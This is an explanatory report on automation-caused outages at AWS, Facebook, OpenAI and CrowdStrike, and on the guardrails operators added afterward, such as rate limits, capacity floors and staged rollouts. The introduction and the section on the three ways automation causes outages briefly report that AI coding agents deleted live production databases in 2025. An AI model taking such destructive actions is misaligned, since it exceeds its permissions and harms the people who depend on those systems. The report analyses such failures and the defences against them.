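# Automation-caused outages and the guardrails operators added afterward

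## How large online services are operated, and what would count as slowing down

An automation-caused outage begins when the software that runs an online service, or a tool with the same powers, makes a wrong change faster than people can stop it. The best-known cases are the outage of Amazon's S3 storage service in February 2017, Facebook's disappearance from the internet in October 2021, the CrowdStrike security update that crashed Windows computers in July 2024, and the failure of Amazon's DynamoDB database service in October 2025. In 2025, some coding agents also caused such outages by deleting live databases. These agents are AI models that write code and run commands, often with their user's permissions.

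Operators usually respond to such failures with guardrails, which are technical or procedural limits on what a tool, person or agent can do to production. Production means the live systems and data that users depend on, as opposed to copies for development or testing. It is less clear whether the failures also slowed the move to autonomous operations, in which software runs live systems without a person approving each action.

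### Servers, control planes and the need for automation

A large online service runs on a fleet of thousands of nearly identical servers spread across several data centers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out such servers and the services that run on them, so a failure at AWS can take down many other companies' sites at once. AWS groups its data centers into Regions and splits each Region into Availability Zones, so that a flood or power cut in one zone leaves the others running.

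AWS's *Control planes and data planes* describes the usual division of an online service into two parts. The data plane does the work customers want, such as reading a stored file. The control plane configures and manages the service. Launching a rented server, for example, is a control-plane job that involves finding a physical machine with room, connecting it to the network, preparing a disk, issuing credentials, and applying the security rules. Once the server is running, it belongs to the data plane. Control planes have more components than data planes, which makes them statistically more likely to fail. They can also create and delete resources, so a wrong instruction there can do a great deal of harm.

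Changes reach the fleet in two main forms. A deployment replaces the program on the servers with a newer version. A configuration change alters a setting that the program reads, such as a list of network addresses, and it can take effect everywhere within seconds if nothing holds it back. Changes to production cause most outages, according to Beekley (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*. (An SRE, or site reliability engineer, keeps live services running.)

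Large online services require too many changes for people to make them all by hand. Meta, Facebook's parent company, makes more than 100,000 deployments a week across more than 10,000 services, according to *Conveyor*, a talk about its deployment system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a service like DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of entries in DNS, the internet's address book, and that software updates them as machines fail or are added. Google's *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* reports that the company's computing power grew more than a thousandfold in twenty years while its effort per server fell.

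Operators need automation for speed as much as for volume. In a book chapter on its history of automation, Google describes wanting in 2008 to move the database behind its advertising business onto a system that automatically shifted programs between machines, often once or twice a week. Each time a main copy of the database moved, a spare copy had to take over its duties. This handover, called a failover, took 30 to 90 minutes by hand, but the service needed it done in less than 30 seconds. People couldn't work that fast, so the team wrote a program that met the target 95% of the time. Time spent on routine operations also fell by 95%.

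The same chapter describes five steps from manual to autonomous work, using database failover as the example. At first, an engineer performs the failover by hand. Next, an engineer keeps a private script for it. Then everyone shares a general script, and later the database comes with its own. In the last step, the database detects the problem and fails over automatically. On this scale, an operator that slowed down after an outage would stay at its current step or return to an earlier one.

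Human error is also an argument for automation. Suppose each engineer with dangerous access has a probability *p* of making a mistake that causes a major outage. With *n* such engineers acting independently, the chance of at least one major outage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, sets *p* at 0.1% for illustration. This gives a team of 14 a chance of about 1.4%, and a hundred such teams, or 1,400 people, a chance above 75%. Under the remedy they propose, automation makes each production change, software checks it beforehand, or an engineer uses an emergency route ("break-glass" access) that leaves an audit record. Czapiński and Wolafka accept that automation makes mistakes too, but argue that engineers need to fix an automated mistake only once, whereas people keep joining and leaving the team.

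### Three ways automation causes an outage

In some outages, a person gives a mistaken command and a tool carries it out at scale. In the 2017 S3 outage, an engineer following an established playbook meant to remove a few servers but entered one input incorrectly, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. The tool executed the command as typed and removed a larger set of servers.

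In other outages, an automated system acts wrongly by itself. Google's chapter describes a large storage cluster that engineers had set up to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, an automated program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data and was safe to wipe. It erased the whole cluster at once, and the data survived only because there were live copies elsewhere. In the DynamoDB outage of October 2025, two copies of an address-updating program interfered with each other and left the service with no address.

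The newest way automation causes outages is through an AI agent that chooses a destructive action, as in the 2025 deletions of production databases. These incidents deserve their own class because the remedy differs. When ordinary automation misfires, engineers can usually find and correct the faulty rule. A language model picks its next command based on its instructions and context, so there may be no single line to fix, and operators have to set limits mostly outside the model. Amazon's dispute over the role of AI tools in its own outages, between December 2025 and March 2026, is partly about whether an incident belongs in this class or was a person's mistake in using a powerful tool.

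Two of the main cases are harder to classify. For the 2021 outage, Facebook (2021) wrote that "a command was issued" during routine maintenance, without saying by whom or what. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, says the network-management system sent the command. Facebook declined to add anything when the magazine asked about the audit tool that should have stopped it. Since the maintenance was engineers' work, the case fits best with the mistaken commands, but the public record does not settle the question. The 2024 case is a mixture. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes faulty threat-detection data, of a kind its engineers configure, which an automated checker passed because of a bug. Distribution software then sent the data out without a gradual release.

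### The main guardrails

A rate limit, which Amazon also calls velocity control, caps how fast a tool can make changes. It works like the daily limit on a cash machine, which prevents a thief with the card and code from emptying the account in one evening. A minimum-capacity floor blocks any change that would leave too little capacity running. AWS added both to its server-removal tool after the 2017 outage.

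In a staged rollout, the operator releases a change to a small group of machines first and widens it only if they keep working normally. This limits the blast radius, which is how much of a system one mistaken action can damage. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, AWS (2021) said it first releases new code to "one box", a single machine or similarly small unit that typically handles at most a tenth of the requests in its Region or zone. The new code then replaces the old on no more than a third of a Region's machines at a time, and spreads from Region to Region in growing waves. The pipeline waits at least an hour after each one-box stage and at least 12 hours after the first regional wave, and it automatically restores the old version if error rates or delays set off an alarm. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every Region.

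An approval gate is a rule that a second person or system must agree before a change goes ahead. At Google, Czapiński and Wolafka described a relay program that holds an engineer's request until a colleague approves it. Restricted permissions limit each person or program to specific systems. Separating development from production lets engineers make mistakes without affecting the live service. This protection fails if the tools used in development can also change production, which is roughly the position of a coding agent holding live database credentials. Backups let operators restore lost data, but they need to be tested because an untested backup may turn out to be unusable when it is needed.

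Another safeguard is out-of-band access, a separate route by which engineers can reach equipment when the main network is down. In 2021 Facebook lost that route along with its main network and had to send engineers to the data centers in person.

Guardrails are often software themselves and can have bugs. Facebook's tool for auditing dangerous commands and CrowdStrike's checker for faulty updates both failed when they were needed. Most guardrails, such as rate limits, capacity floors and staged rollouts, constrain automation but leave it running unattended. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an account of Meta's deployment system, recommends automated tests and health checks in place of manual validation. Guardrails can therefore allow operators to automate more.

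### A test for slowing down

Slowing down here means a lasting cut in how much automation does without human approval, or a lasting delay in letting it do more. Four questions help distinguish this from a narrower guardrail.

1. Did the operator switch the automation off, and for how long?
2. Did the operator cut its scope for good?
3. Did the operator add human approval where there had been none?
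4. Did the share of work done without approval later rise or fall?

Pausing automation for a few weeks and then restarting it with an extra check counts as a repair rather than slowing down. After the DynamoDB outage, AWS disabled the faulty automation worldwide and said it would fix the defect before turning it back on. Whether that counts as slowing down depends largely on how long the pause lasted. In 2017, AWS added a guardrail when it changed how its tool removed servers but kept the removal itself as a "key operational practice".

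The speed of a single change is separate from whether software makes it unattended. Google Cloud says its rollouts typically take a week. If a company lengthened its rollouts from a day to a week after an outage, every change would arrive later, but software would still make them all unattended.

Approval can also come at different points. At AWS, a teammate must approve each code change before it enters the pipeline, and after that usually nobody watches it go out. Google Cloud requires an approved design document for major changes, and then a second person reviews the code. In both cases a person approves the change, and software controls whether and when it moves from one group of machines to the next. The DynamoDB address updates had no such reviewer for each new plan, and a coding agent may run a command that no one has seen. A new human decision at any of these points counts toward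 slowing down if software previously went ahead without one, but a stricter checklist for an existing reviewer does not.

The delay half of the definition is the hardest to observe. Companies rarely announce automation that they decided not to build.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A post-mortem is an operator's written account of an incident, its causes and the changes made after it. It is often the only source for the exact sequence of events, since outsiders cannot see the logs. However, the party at fault writes it, and the remedies it lists are mostly promises. Five days after its failure, CrowdStrike promised staged releases, but a document from that date cannot show whether the company followed through. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, a blog post about a Google Cloud outage, Hochstein (2025) argues that such write-ups tend to list the precautions engineers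 did not take, which implies sloppiness, and leave out why the earlier decisions had seemed reasonable.

The published accounts are a selected sample as well. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an incident has broad and significant effects on customers and meets further conditions, such as the failure of a large share of control-plane requests. Its page lists 18 summaries from April 2011 to October 2025. Most near misses, including those a guardrail stopped, leave no public record.

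Researchers can pool these documents, but the pool still contains only the incidents that were selected for publication. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched more than 10,000 public incident reports for words related to automation, found 459, and kept 189 after closer reading. People had to help resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation. This is good evidence that operators still need skilled staff, but weak evidence about how often automation fails, because a fault that software repairs in seconds seldom leads to a public report. Czapiński and Wolafka estimated from a sample of post-mortems that Google's Zero Touch Prod approach could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages in scope. Their estimate is a judgment about what would have happened, and they were promoting the approach.

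Researchers can isolate a guardrail's effect in an experiment by giving an agent the same task many times, with and without the guardrail, and counting the destructive actions. A single outage doesn't allow that comparison. But test systems are smaller and tidier than production, and the experimenter has to think of the failure in advance. The DynamoDB outage happened only because an unusually slow program, a fast one and a clean-up job coincided, a combination few test designers would have thought to try. Experiments also can't show what operators chose to do after a real failure.

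Deployment data are the best source for judging whether operators slowed down, because they record what operators did. Grubic and colleagues report that 12% of Meta's services had fully automated deployment in early 2018. By 2023, 97% of the deployment pipelines for services that run in containers, a standard way of packaging software, were fully automated. The Facebook outage happened between those dates, in 2021. The two figures measure slightly different things, and both concern software releases, whereas the outage began with a network command. Automation could have risen across the company even if Meta had added an approval rule for the kind of command that caused the outage. The figures also come from Meta itself, and they don't show what the share would have been without the outage.

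Surveys can cover the many companies that publish neither post-mortems nor deployment figures, and they can include questions about motives, such as whether a manager held back an agent because of an outage or because of its cost. But the answers may not match what companies do. A manager may report that every agent action needs approval because that is the written policy, even though engineers have turned off the approval prompts.

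## Two mistaken commands: Amazon S3 in 2017 and Facebook in 2021

### Amazon S3, February 2017

Amazon S3 stores files for other companies' websites and apps. On February 28, 2017, its billing system was running slowly in AWS's Northern Virginia Region, and the S3 team was looking for the cause. At 9:37 AM Pacific time, an engineer on the team ran a command to remove servers but entered one of its inputs incorrectly. AWS later explained that the command was meant for a part of S3 that the billing process uses, but the extra servers it removed supported two other parts.

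The index records where S3 keeps every file in the Region, and S3 can't read, list, store or delete a file without it. The placement subsystem finds room for new files and needs a working index to do so. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 couldn't serve requests while they restarted.

AWS builds S3 to survive the loss of many servers, but the restart was slow because the company had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger Regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously over that time, and checking that its records were intact took longer than the team expected. By 12:26 PM, almost three hours after the command, the index had enough servers to begin handling reads, lists and deletions. It recovered fully at 1:18 PM. The placement subsystem recovered at 1:54 PM, and only then could customers store new files normally. The outage lasted 4 hours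 and 17 minutes.

Other AWS services that rely on S3 failed along with it. Customers couldn't launch new servers in the Region, for example, and some services had a backlog to clear after S3 was back. AWS also had trouble telling customers what was wrong, because the console its staff used to update the public status page depended on S3. For the first two hours, staff posted updates on Twitter and in a text banner on the page.

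Besides adding a rate limit and a capacity floor to the removal tool, AWS began auditing its other operational tools for similar protections. To speed up recovery, the S3 team immediately started work it had planned for later in 2017, dividing the index into cells, small partitions that run separately. A fault in one cell affects less of the index, and engineers can rehearse restarting a cell more easily than restarting a whole Region's index. AWS also made the status page's console run across several Regions, so that a failure in one of them would no longer prevent updates to the page.

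AWS said it had finished changing the tool and the console, but the audit and the new cells were still in progress. It gave no results for the audit. After the DynamoDB outage of 2025, it was still adding similar caps, which it called velocity control.

None of these changes required a second person to approve an engineer's command. AWS faulted the tool for letting engineers remove too much capacity too quickly, but it kept removing capacity as a routine practice.

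### How the two limits work

An example shows what a rate limit and a capacity floor each do. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 servers and needs at least 800 to handle its traffic. An engineer wants to remove 50 but types 500.

Without limits, the tool removes all 500 within seconds. The service is then 300 servers short, and each remaining server receives twice its usual load. Many of them may fail too, and the engineer has had no time to notice the mistake.

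Now suppose the tool can remove only 10 servers a minute, so the intended job would take 5 minutes. If the tool is still removing servers after that, the engineer can see that something is wrong and has another 15 minutes to stop it before the service drops to 800 servers. If no person or alarm notices, a rate limit on its own only delays the failure.

A floor of 800 servers works even if nobody notices the mistake, because the tool calculates that the command would leave 500 and refuses it. But the floor lets smaller mistakes through. If the engineer types 150, the service keeps 850 servers and continues to work, but it has only 50 to spare if a power cut takes out more. The rate limit helps here because the removal takes 15 minutes instead of the expected 5, which gives the engineer more time to notice.

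A single floor for the whole service can also fail to protect the most important servers. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 servers hold the index, and a mistaken command removes 150 servers, including all of those 100. The total is still above 800, but the service has no index. This resembles what happened in 2017, when the engineer's command affected subsystems other than the intended one, so AWS's new floor applies to each subsystem separately. Operators also have to update the floors as traffic changes. If traffic grows by a fifth, the example service needs 960 servers, and a floor of 800 would no longer protect it.

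Both limits work the same way whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent issues the command, because they depend on the size and speed of the change, not the reason for it.

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's data centers exchange data over the backbone, a private network of tens of thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable. Smaller facilities around the world connect the backbone to the public internet. When someone opens the app, it sends a request to the nearest of these facilities, which forwards it over the backbone to a large data center. The data center then sends back the posts and messages.

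Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router, the device that directs traffic. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) explains that during one of these jobs, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead cut every connection in it. In a later account of its monitoring systems, Meta (2023) added that the operation had drained traffic from all the backbone routers at once. Draining a router means moving its traffic to other routers so that engineers can work on it. This is normally harmless, but on October 4 no routers were left to take over the traffic.

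The loss of the backbone then set off a second failure, which involved two basic internet systems, DNS and BGP. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a server. A company's name servers hold the official translations, and other networks keep copies for a limited time. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. When a network withdraws one of these announcements, called a route, other networks stop sending traffic for those addresses through that network.

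Facebook ran its name servers in the smaller facilities and had designed them to withdraw their routes if they lost contact with the data centers. That makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because users' requests then go to a healthy one. This time every facility lost contact at once, so all the name servers withdrew their routes. They were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer find them.

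Measurements from outside the company support this order of events. *Facebook Outage Analysis* (Medina, 2021), an account by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, records the withdrawals at about 15:39 UTC, with users unable to look up Facebook's address a minute later. Connection errors had appeared just before the DNS failure, as one would expect if the backbone went down first. One broad route covering half of the name servers stayed in place throughout, but traffic sent along it got no further than the edge of Facebook's network, so keeping the routes up would probably not have kept the service running. Most users could reach Facebook again by about 22:45 UTC. The outage lasted about seven hours by Medina's measurements and more than six by Meta's account.

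The damage also spread beyond Facebook. Geoff Huston's *Learning from Facebook's mistakes* (APNIC, 2021) explains that Facebook let other networks keep copies of its addresses only briefly, so its names disappeared from the internet almost at once. Phones and web pages kept trying to look them up. *Gazing into the VOID* (Nolan, 2021) reports that these repeated requests raised traffic to DNS servers elsewhere by up to 30 times, and some of those servers couldn't handle the load.

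### The audit tool that failed

A bug kept Facebook's tool for auditing dangerous commands from stopping this one. Two security experts told Communications of the ACM that the bug was not the main problem. Fred Cohen, who runs a security consultancy, argued that all tools have bugs and that no single action should be able to do so much damage. Johnny Young, formerly of IBM's cloud division, said that if Facebook's account was accurate, a hacker inside the network could have taken it all down with one command. Neither had inside knowledge of Facebook's systems, but their argument relies only on the fact that one faulty check was enough to let the command through, which Facebook's own account confirms.

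A second safeguard would have helped most if it worked differently from the first. An audit tool has to predict a command's effects, while a cap on how many routers can be out of service at once only requires counting them, much like the floor in AWS's removal tool. Suppose each safeguard misses one dangerous command in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if both rely on the same faulty list of routers, they may fail together, and the second adds little protection.

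Facebook never explained in writing what the command was, what the bug did, how long the bug had been there, or how the company repaired it. It also didn't say whether anyone had tested the tool against a command that would disconnect the whole backbone. An operator with a similar audit tool therefore can't tell from the written accounts whether that tool has the same flaw. Huston had criticized Facebook's first, four-paragraph statement as uninformative. After the fuller post appeared the next day, he argued that the whole industry needed to learn from such failures, as aviation does. Meta's engineers may have told conference audiences more in 2022. The program of @Scale (2022), a conference on running very large systems, lists *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by Santosh Janardhan, the infrastructure chief who wrote Facebook's post. Richard (2022) gave another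 talk under the same title two months later.

### Engineers locked out of their own systems

Facebook's engineers normally worked on the backbone over the network that had just failed, and the out-of-band route for such emergencies was down too. Losing DNS also broke many of the internal tools the engineers would have used to find the cause. Employees lost their email and internal messaging, and Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reported that their digital badges stopped opening the offices.

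The failure of the out-of-band route puzzled other network engineers. On a network operators' mailing list, Hauke Lampe guessed that Facebook had separate access to only a few outward-facing routers in each data center, because a dedicated line to the switch in every rack would be too expensive. Nussbacher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, replied that out-of-band access shouldn't depend on the company's own routes at all. Facebook has not explained in writing why the route failed.

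Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centers. It had designed these buildings to be hard to enter, and the routers inside to be hard to alter even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to complete the secure access procedures before they could start work.

After restoring the backbone, Facebook's engineers couldn't switch everything back on at once. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed the caches, which hold frequently used data. Facebook had practiced for this in its "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data center or a whole region offline. The engineers brought services back gradually, and there were no further systemwide failures. But Meta reported that some monitoring systems received 4 to 10 times their usual daily peak load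 as engineers and reconnecting machines queried them at the same time, and that these systems ran poorly for several hours.

Janardhan wrote that the hardening against intruders had slowed the recovery, but that much better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from what he hoped would be a rare event. A rough calculation supports him. The *Communications of the ACM* article cites an estimate of about $60 million for Facebook's losses, or around $10 million for each hour of the outage. Facebook didn't say how much time the security procedures added. If they added two hours, they cost the company about $20 million once, while an intruder in a data center could do far more harm and might try on any day.

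But the choice was this stark only because the remote routes had failed. Huston recommended that a company run its control systems on separate equipment, with their own routes and DNS names. With a working route of that kind, Facebook's engineers could have repaired the backbone remotely, and the strict building security would have delayed them little or not at all. Such a route also gives attackers another way in, so it needs strong protection, and its login system has to work when the main network is down. Strict physical security also doesn't prevent the danger Young described, a destructive command from someone already inside the network.

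Medina recalls that Google had a similar lockout in 2019, two years before Facebook's, when a maintenance operation accidentally shut down all the network controllers for one region. The engineers needed the same network to reach the controllers, and the outage lasted about four hours.

OpenAI had a similar failure on December 11, 2024. It runs its services on Kubernetes, software that places programs on groups of machines called clusters and keeps them running. To improve reliability, the company introduced a service to monitor the Kubernetes control plane in detail. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the new service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request used more resources in a larger cluster. The test cluster was too small to show the problem. In the large clusters, thousands of machines sent these requests at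 the same time and overwhelmed the control plane. OpenAI's programs also needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Stored copies of the addresses kept the programs working for about 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the rollout continued.

OpenAI's engineers received an alert at 3:13 PM Pacific time and had identified the cause by 3:16 PM. They needed only to remove the new service, but they had to do it through the control plane, which was too busy to respond, so finding the cause quickly did little to shorten the outage. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests and giving the control plane more computing power, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 PM and the last at 7:38 PM.

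OpenAI said it planned five remedies. It would roll out all infrastructure changes in phases, monitoring the health of both the clusters and the services on them. It would deliberately release bad changes to test whether its systems caught and reversed them. It would build an emergency route to the control plane that works under any load, and make its services less dependent on the control plane. Finally, it would speed up recovery with better caching, limits on how quickly restarting programs can draw on shared resources, and regular drills in replacing a whole cluster. None of these remedies required a person to approve changes that previously needed no approval.

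### What Meta changed afterward

In its 2021 post, Facebook promised to strengthen its testing and drills and to look for ways to simulate the loss of the whole backbone, which it had never done in a drill. Unlike AWS's post, it didn't list specific repairs. Meta's later papers and talks give more detail, though only some connect the changes to the outage.

Seven months after the outage, Meta (2022) described BellJar, a system for testing whether a service can recover from a total failure. BellJar gives engineers a set of machines cut off from everything else at Meta, including DNS, the configuration system and the other services a program normally relies on. The engineers list the few things they expect to have in an emergency, and BellJar reconnects only those, then runs the engineers' recovery instructions. If the service doesn't start, it depends on something missing from the list. A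 team can repeat the test automatically before every release, so they can find a change that would block recovery before it reaches production.

The tests revealed problems much like those of October 2021. Some emergency tools depended on Meta's web front end because someone had added an authorization check that used it. Tools throughout the company depended on DNS, often because engineers had forgotten that it was a separate system that could fail. Meta began changing many of its tools to accept numerical addresses, and it built access controls for emergency tools that work with each team's existing permissions. Some of the conflict between security and recovery was therefore avoidable, since a permission check doesn't have to depend on the system engineers are trying to repair. The article doesn't mention the 2021 outage, and Meta may have started the work before it.

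*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at Meta in which engineers needed these tools. A faulty update made a scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs, shut down jobs that should have kept running. One of these was a database that the scheduler needed, so the scheduler stopped too, and the engineers couldn't use it to reverse the update. They used BellJar's tools to start a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code disabled, which restored the system. A staged rollout had confined the update to one data center, and the engineers moved users' traffic elsewhere, so most users saw only a short interruption.

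Lopreiato and colleagues say the 2021 outage taught lessons about how basic systems interact during recovery. Their case is good evidence that the new tools and the staged rollout worked together at least once, but it also shows that circular dependencies can still get past the tests. Meta has since made recovery drills mandatory for the team, because engineers rarely use the emergency tools and could make mistakes with them under pressure. Nolan had raised this concern the day after the Facebook outage, when she wrote that failed automation may leave engineers dependent on manual procedures they are out of practice with.

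Meta also widened its storm drills. Its history of its disaster-recovery program (Meta, 2023) describes shutting down and restarting all the servers in a region, and disconnecting two regions at once. More recently, Meta has cut the power to large production regions without moving their work away first. It attributes these power drills to risks such as the threat to Europe's electricity supply in 2022. None of these accounts describes the drill that Facebook said it would look into, a simulated loss of the entire backbone. BellJar comes closest, since it recreates a total outage for one system at a time.

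Meta calls the outage a catalyst for changes to its monitoring systems, and says it also studied dozens of smaller incidents so as not to rely too heavily on one case. It set a rule that every monitoring service must survive the loss of its largest region. Software checks this by moving each service's work out of a region about once every 30 days. The software picks the day and makes the move without human intervention, while on-call engineers watch for problems. Meta also prepared to drop less important queries in an emergency, which can cut the load by more than half.

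Meta rejected a proposal to keep monitoring systems on another company's equipment, where they would survive a failure of its own. Moving everything would have cost too much. A smaller backup was possible, but Meta would have had to guess in advance what data its engineers would need, and the engineers would have had to use unfamiliar tools in a crisis. These objections are reasonable, but the decision leaves Meta's monitoring dependent on its own infrastructure, as it was in 2021.

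The safeguards that most directly address the original mistake govern how Meta changes its network. In an article on its data-center networks, Meta (2024) lists the 2021 outage among several that began with a change. It now updates network devices in phases and stops automatically if too many fail their health checks. With a threshold of 5%, for example, a phase of 200 devices would stop once more than 10 were unhealthy. Over two years, Meta combined its separate health checks into one system for data centers and backbones. Among other things, the system tests whether engineers can still reach a device by its normal and out-of-band addresses. Meta first tests changes to routing rules on a simulated network that spans several regions, where it checks whether routers can be drained safely.

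The same article describes a program to control large changes to the production network. Meta started the program because people were making these changes by various means, some without enough protection. So three years after the outage, Meta was still closing ways around its own safeguards. The program includes "administrative and system controls", which could mean that some changes now need a person's approval, but Meta doesn't say so.

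Meta has both limited and extended its automation on the backbone. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes the network that links Meta's data centers as eight parallel networks, called planes, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. A policy limits how many routers engineers may drain at one site at once. If Facebook had enforced such a limit at every site in October 2021, each site would have kept some working routers. Iqbal and colleagues don't say when the policy began, discuss the outage, or explain how one command got past the separation between planes.

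They do show that software has taken over work that engineers used to do. Meta originally split traffic equally among the planes, which wasted capacity when one plane was weaker than the rest. In their example, seven planes can each carry 5 units of traffic and the eighth only 3. An equal split overloads the weakest plane once the total exceeds 8 × 3 = 24 units. Engineers on call could raise the limit to 7 × 5 = 35 by draining that plane, but they had to analyze the situation and make the change by hand. Since early 2024, software has split traffic in proportion to each plane's capacity, which in principle lets the network use nearly all 38 units.

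This software can affect every plane, so Meta added guardrails to it. Before each change, the software simulates the result and holds the change back if important traffic would suffer. Only one plane's controller can make a change at a time, and if the controllers repeatedly fail to find a safe setting, the network returns to an equal split. Engineers don't approve individual changes. Iqbal and colleagues write that one practical reason for automating this work was that traffic from AI training and other uses was growing faster than Meta could build new capacity, which left less room for inefficient routing.

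## The CrowdStrike update failure of July 2024

### Two channels for updates

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that organizations install on laptops, desktops and servers. The program on each computer, called the sensor, watches for signs of an attack and can block it. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything that happens on the machine and is harder for malware to disable. But a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas Windows can keep running when an ordinary app crashes.

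In July 2024 CrowdStrike updated its sensor through two channels. One carried new versions of the sensor software, which come out about ten times a year, according to a support page from Mount Holyoke College. CrowdStrike tested each version on its own computers, then released it to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, and Microsoft certified each version for Windows.

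The other channel carried small data files called Rapid Response Content, which define the patterns of behavior the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day. According to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024), Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a House subcommittee that September that each update had gone to all customers "in one session" before the outage. An automated checker called the Content Validator examined the files first. But CrowdStrike classed them as configuration rather than code, so they skipped the staged rollout that every new version of the software went through. Skipping the rollout would have been safe only if no data file could crash the program that read it.

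### How one extra field crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a template the company introduced in February 2024 to detect the misuse of named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. A template is a kind of form built into the sensor's code. Each field stands for one fact about an event on the computer, and CrowdStrike's engineers fill in the patterns they want the sensor to match. The named-pipe template defined 21 fields, but the code that collected the facts supplied only 20.

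The mismatch stayed hidden for almost five months because nothing required the sensor to read the 21st field. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches any value, in that field, and so did the four updates it released for the template in March and April.

On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more filled-in templates, aimed at named pipes that attackers had recently begun to use. One of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed it because the template's definition allowed 21 fields. On customers' computers, the sensor then tried to compare the pattern with a 21st fact that didn't exist. Its list held only 20 memory addresses, so it read past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and treated the next few bytes as another address, which was invalid. CrowdStrike had designed this part of the sensor to tolerate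 faulty content, but it couldn't recover from an out-of-bounds read in the kernel, and Windows crashed.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the update: the template had passed a stress test in March, engineers trusted the validator, and the earlier updates had worked. The stress test and the earlier updates had never used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the field worked. The validator considered the field but assumed the wrong number of inputs.

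### Why recovery took days

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Macs and Linux machines didn't crash, and neither did Windows machines that were offline during that period.

Airlines canceled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, hospitals canceled surgeries, and the outage disrupted emergency call centers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone $5.4 billion.

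Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't received it, but did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor stores its data files on disk, and its kernel component starts before most other programs so that it can catch malware that starts early. Many machines therefore loaded the faulty file again at every restart and crashed before they could download the corrected one. A technician typically had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the file.

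CrowdStrike's customers had millions of computers to fix. Facebook's engineers also had to make repairs in person in 2021, but only at a limited number of data centers. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours of work. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22. By July 29, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

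### The six findings

CrowdStrike published its root cause analysis on August 6, with six findings and at least one fix for each. Some fixes repair this bug, and others would also limit the damage from different faults.

| What CrowdStrike found | What it changed | What the change protects against |
|---|---|---|
| When CrowdStrike built the sensor, no tool compared the number of fields in a template with the number of inputs in the code. | The build tool has made this comparison since July 27. It found no other template with the wrong number. | The same mismatch in any template |
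| The sensor didn't check that an input existed before reading it. | CrowdStrike added the check on July 25 and corrected the code to supply 21 inputs. It planned to send both fixes to existing sensors by August 9. | This bug, and other reads past the end of the same list |
| Tests of new templates used too few kinds of pattern. | Automated tests now put a specific pattern in every field. | Faults in fields that a wildcard would hide |
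| The Content Validator assumed the sensor would have 21 inputs. | The validator now allows only a wildcard in the 21st field of this template. CrowdStrike planned a broader check for August 19. | This bug, then the same mismatch elsewhere |
| CrowdStrike tested a new template with one sample update but didn't repeat the test for later updates. | It now tests every update. | Any fault that appears on a test machine |
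| Updates went to all customers at once. | CrowdStrike now releases them in stages, and customers can choose when and where to install them. | Any fault that appears on the first machines to receive an update |

The new check on inputs works somewhat like the capacity floor AWS added after the S3 outage, since it blocks a harmful action regardless of the cause. But engineers have to know in advance which action to block, whereas a staged rollout can limit the damage from a fault they didn't foresee, provided the fault appears early in the rollout.

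If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours before going further, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A sudden crash is one of the easiest faults to notice, and CrowdStrike withdrew the actual update after 78 minutes, so a similar response would have come before the update reached the other 99%. Technicians would still have had to repair the 85,000 machines by hand, so testing on CrowdStrike's own machines matters too.

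Staged rollouts work less well when the first machines updated differ from the rest. Sophos, another security vendor, advises customers to include servers in their first stage, because a fault that affects only a server application might otherwise appear too late. A fault that takes days to develop could also pass through every stage before anyone noticed it.

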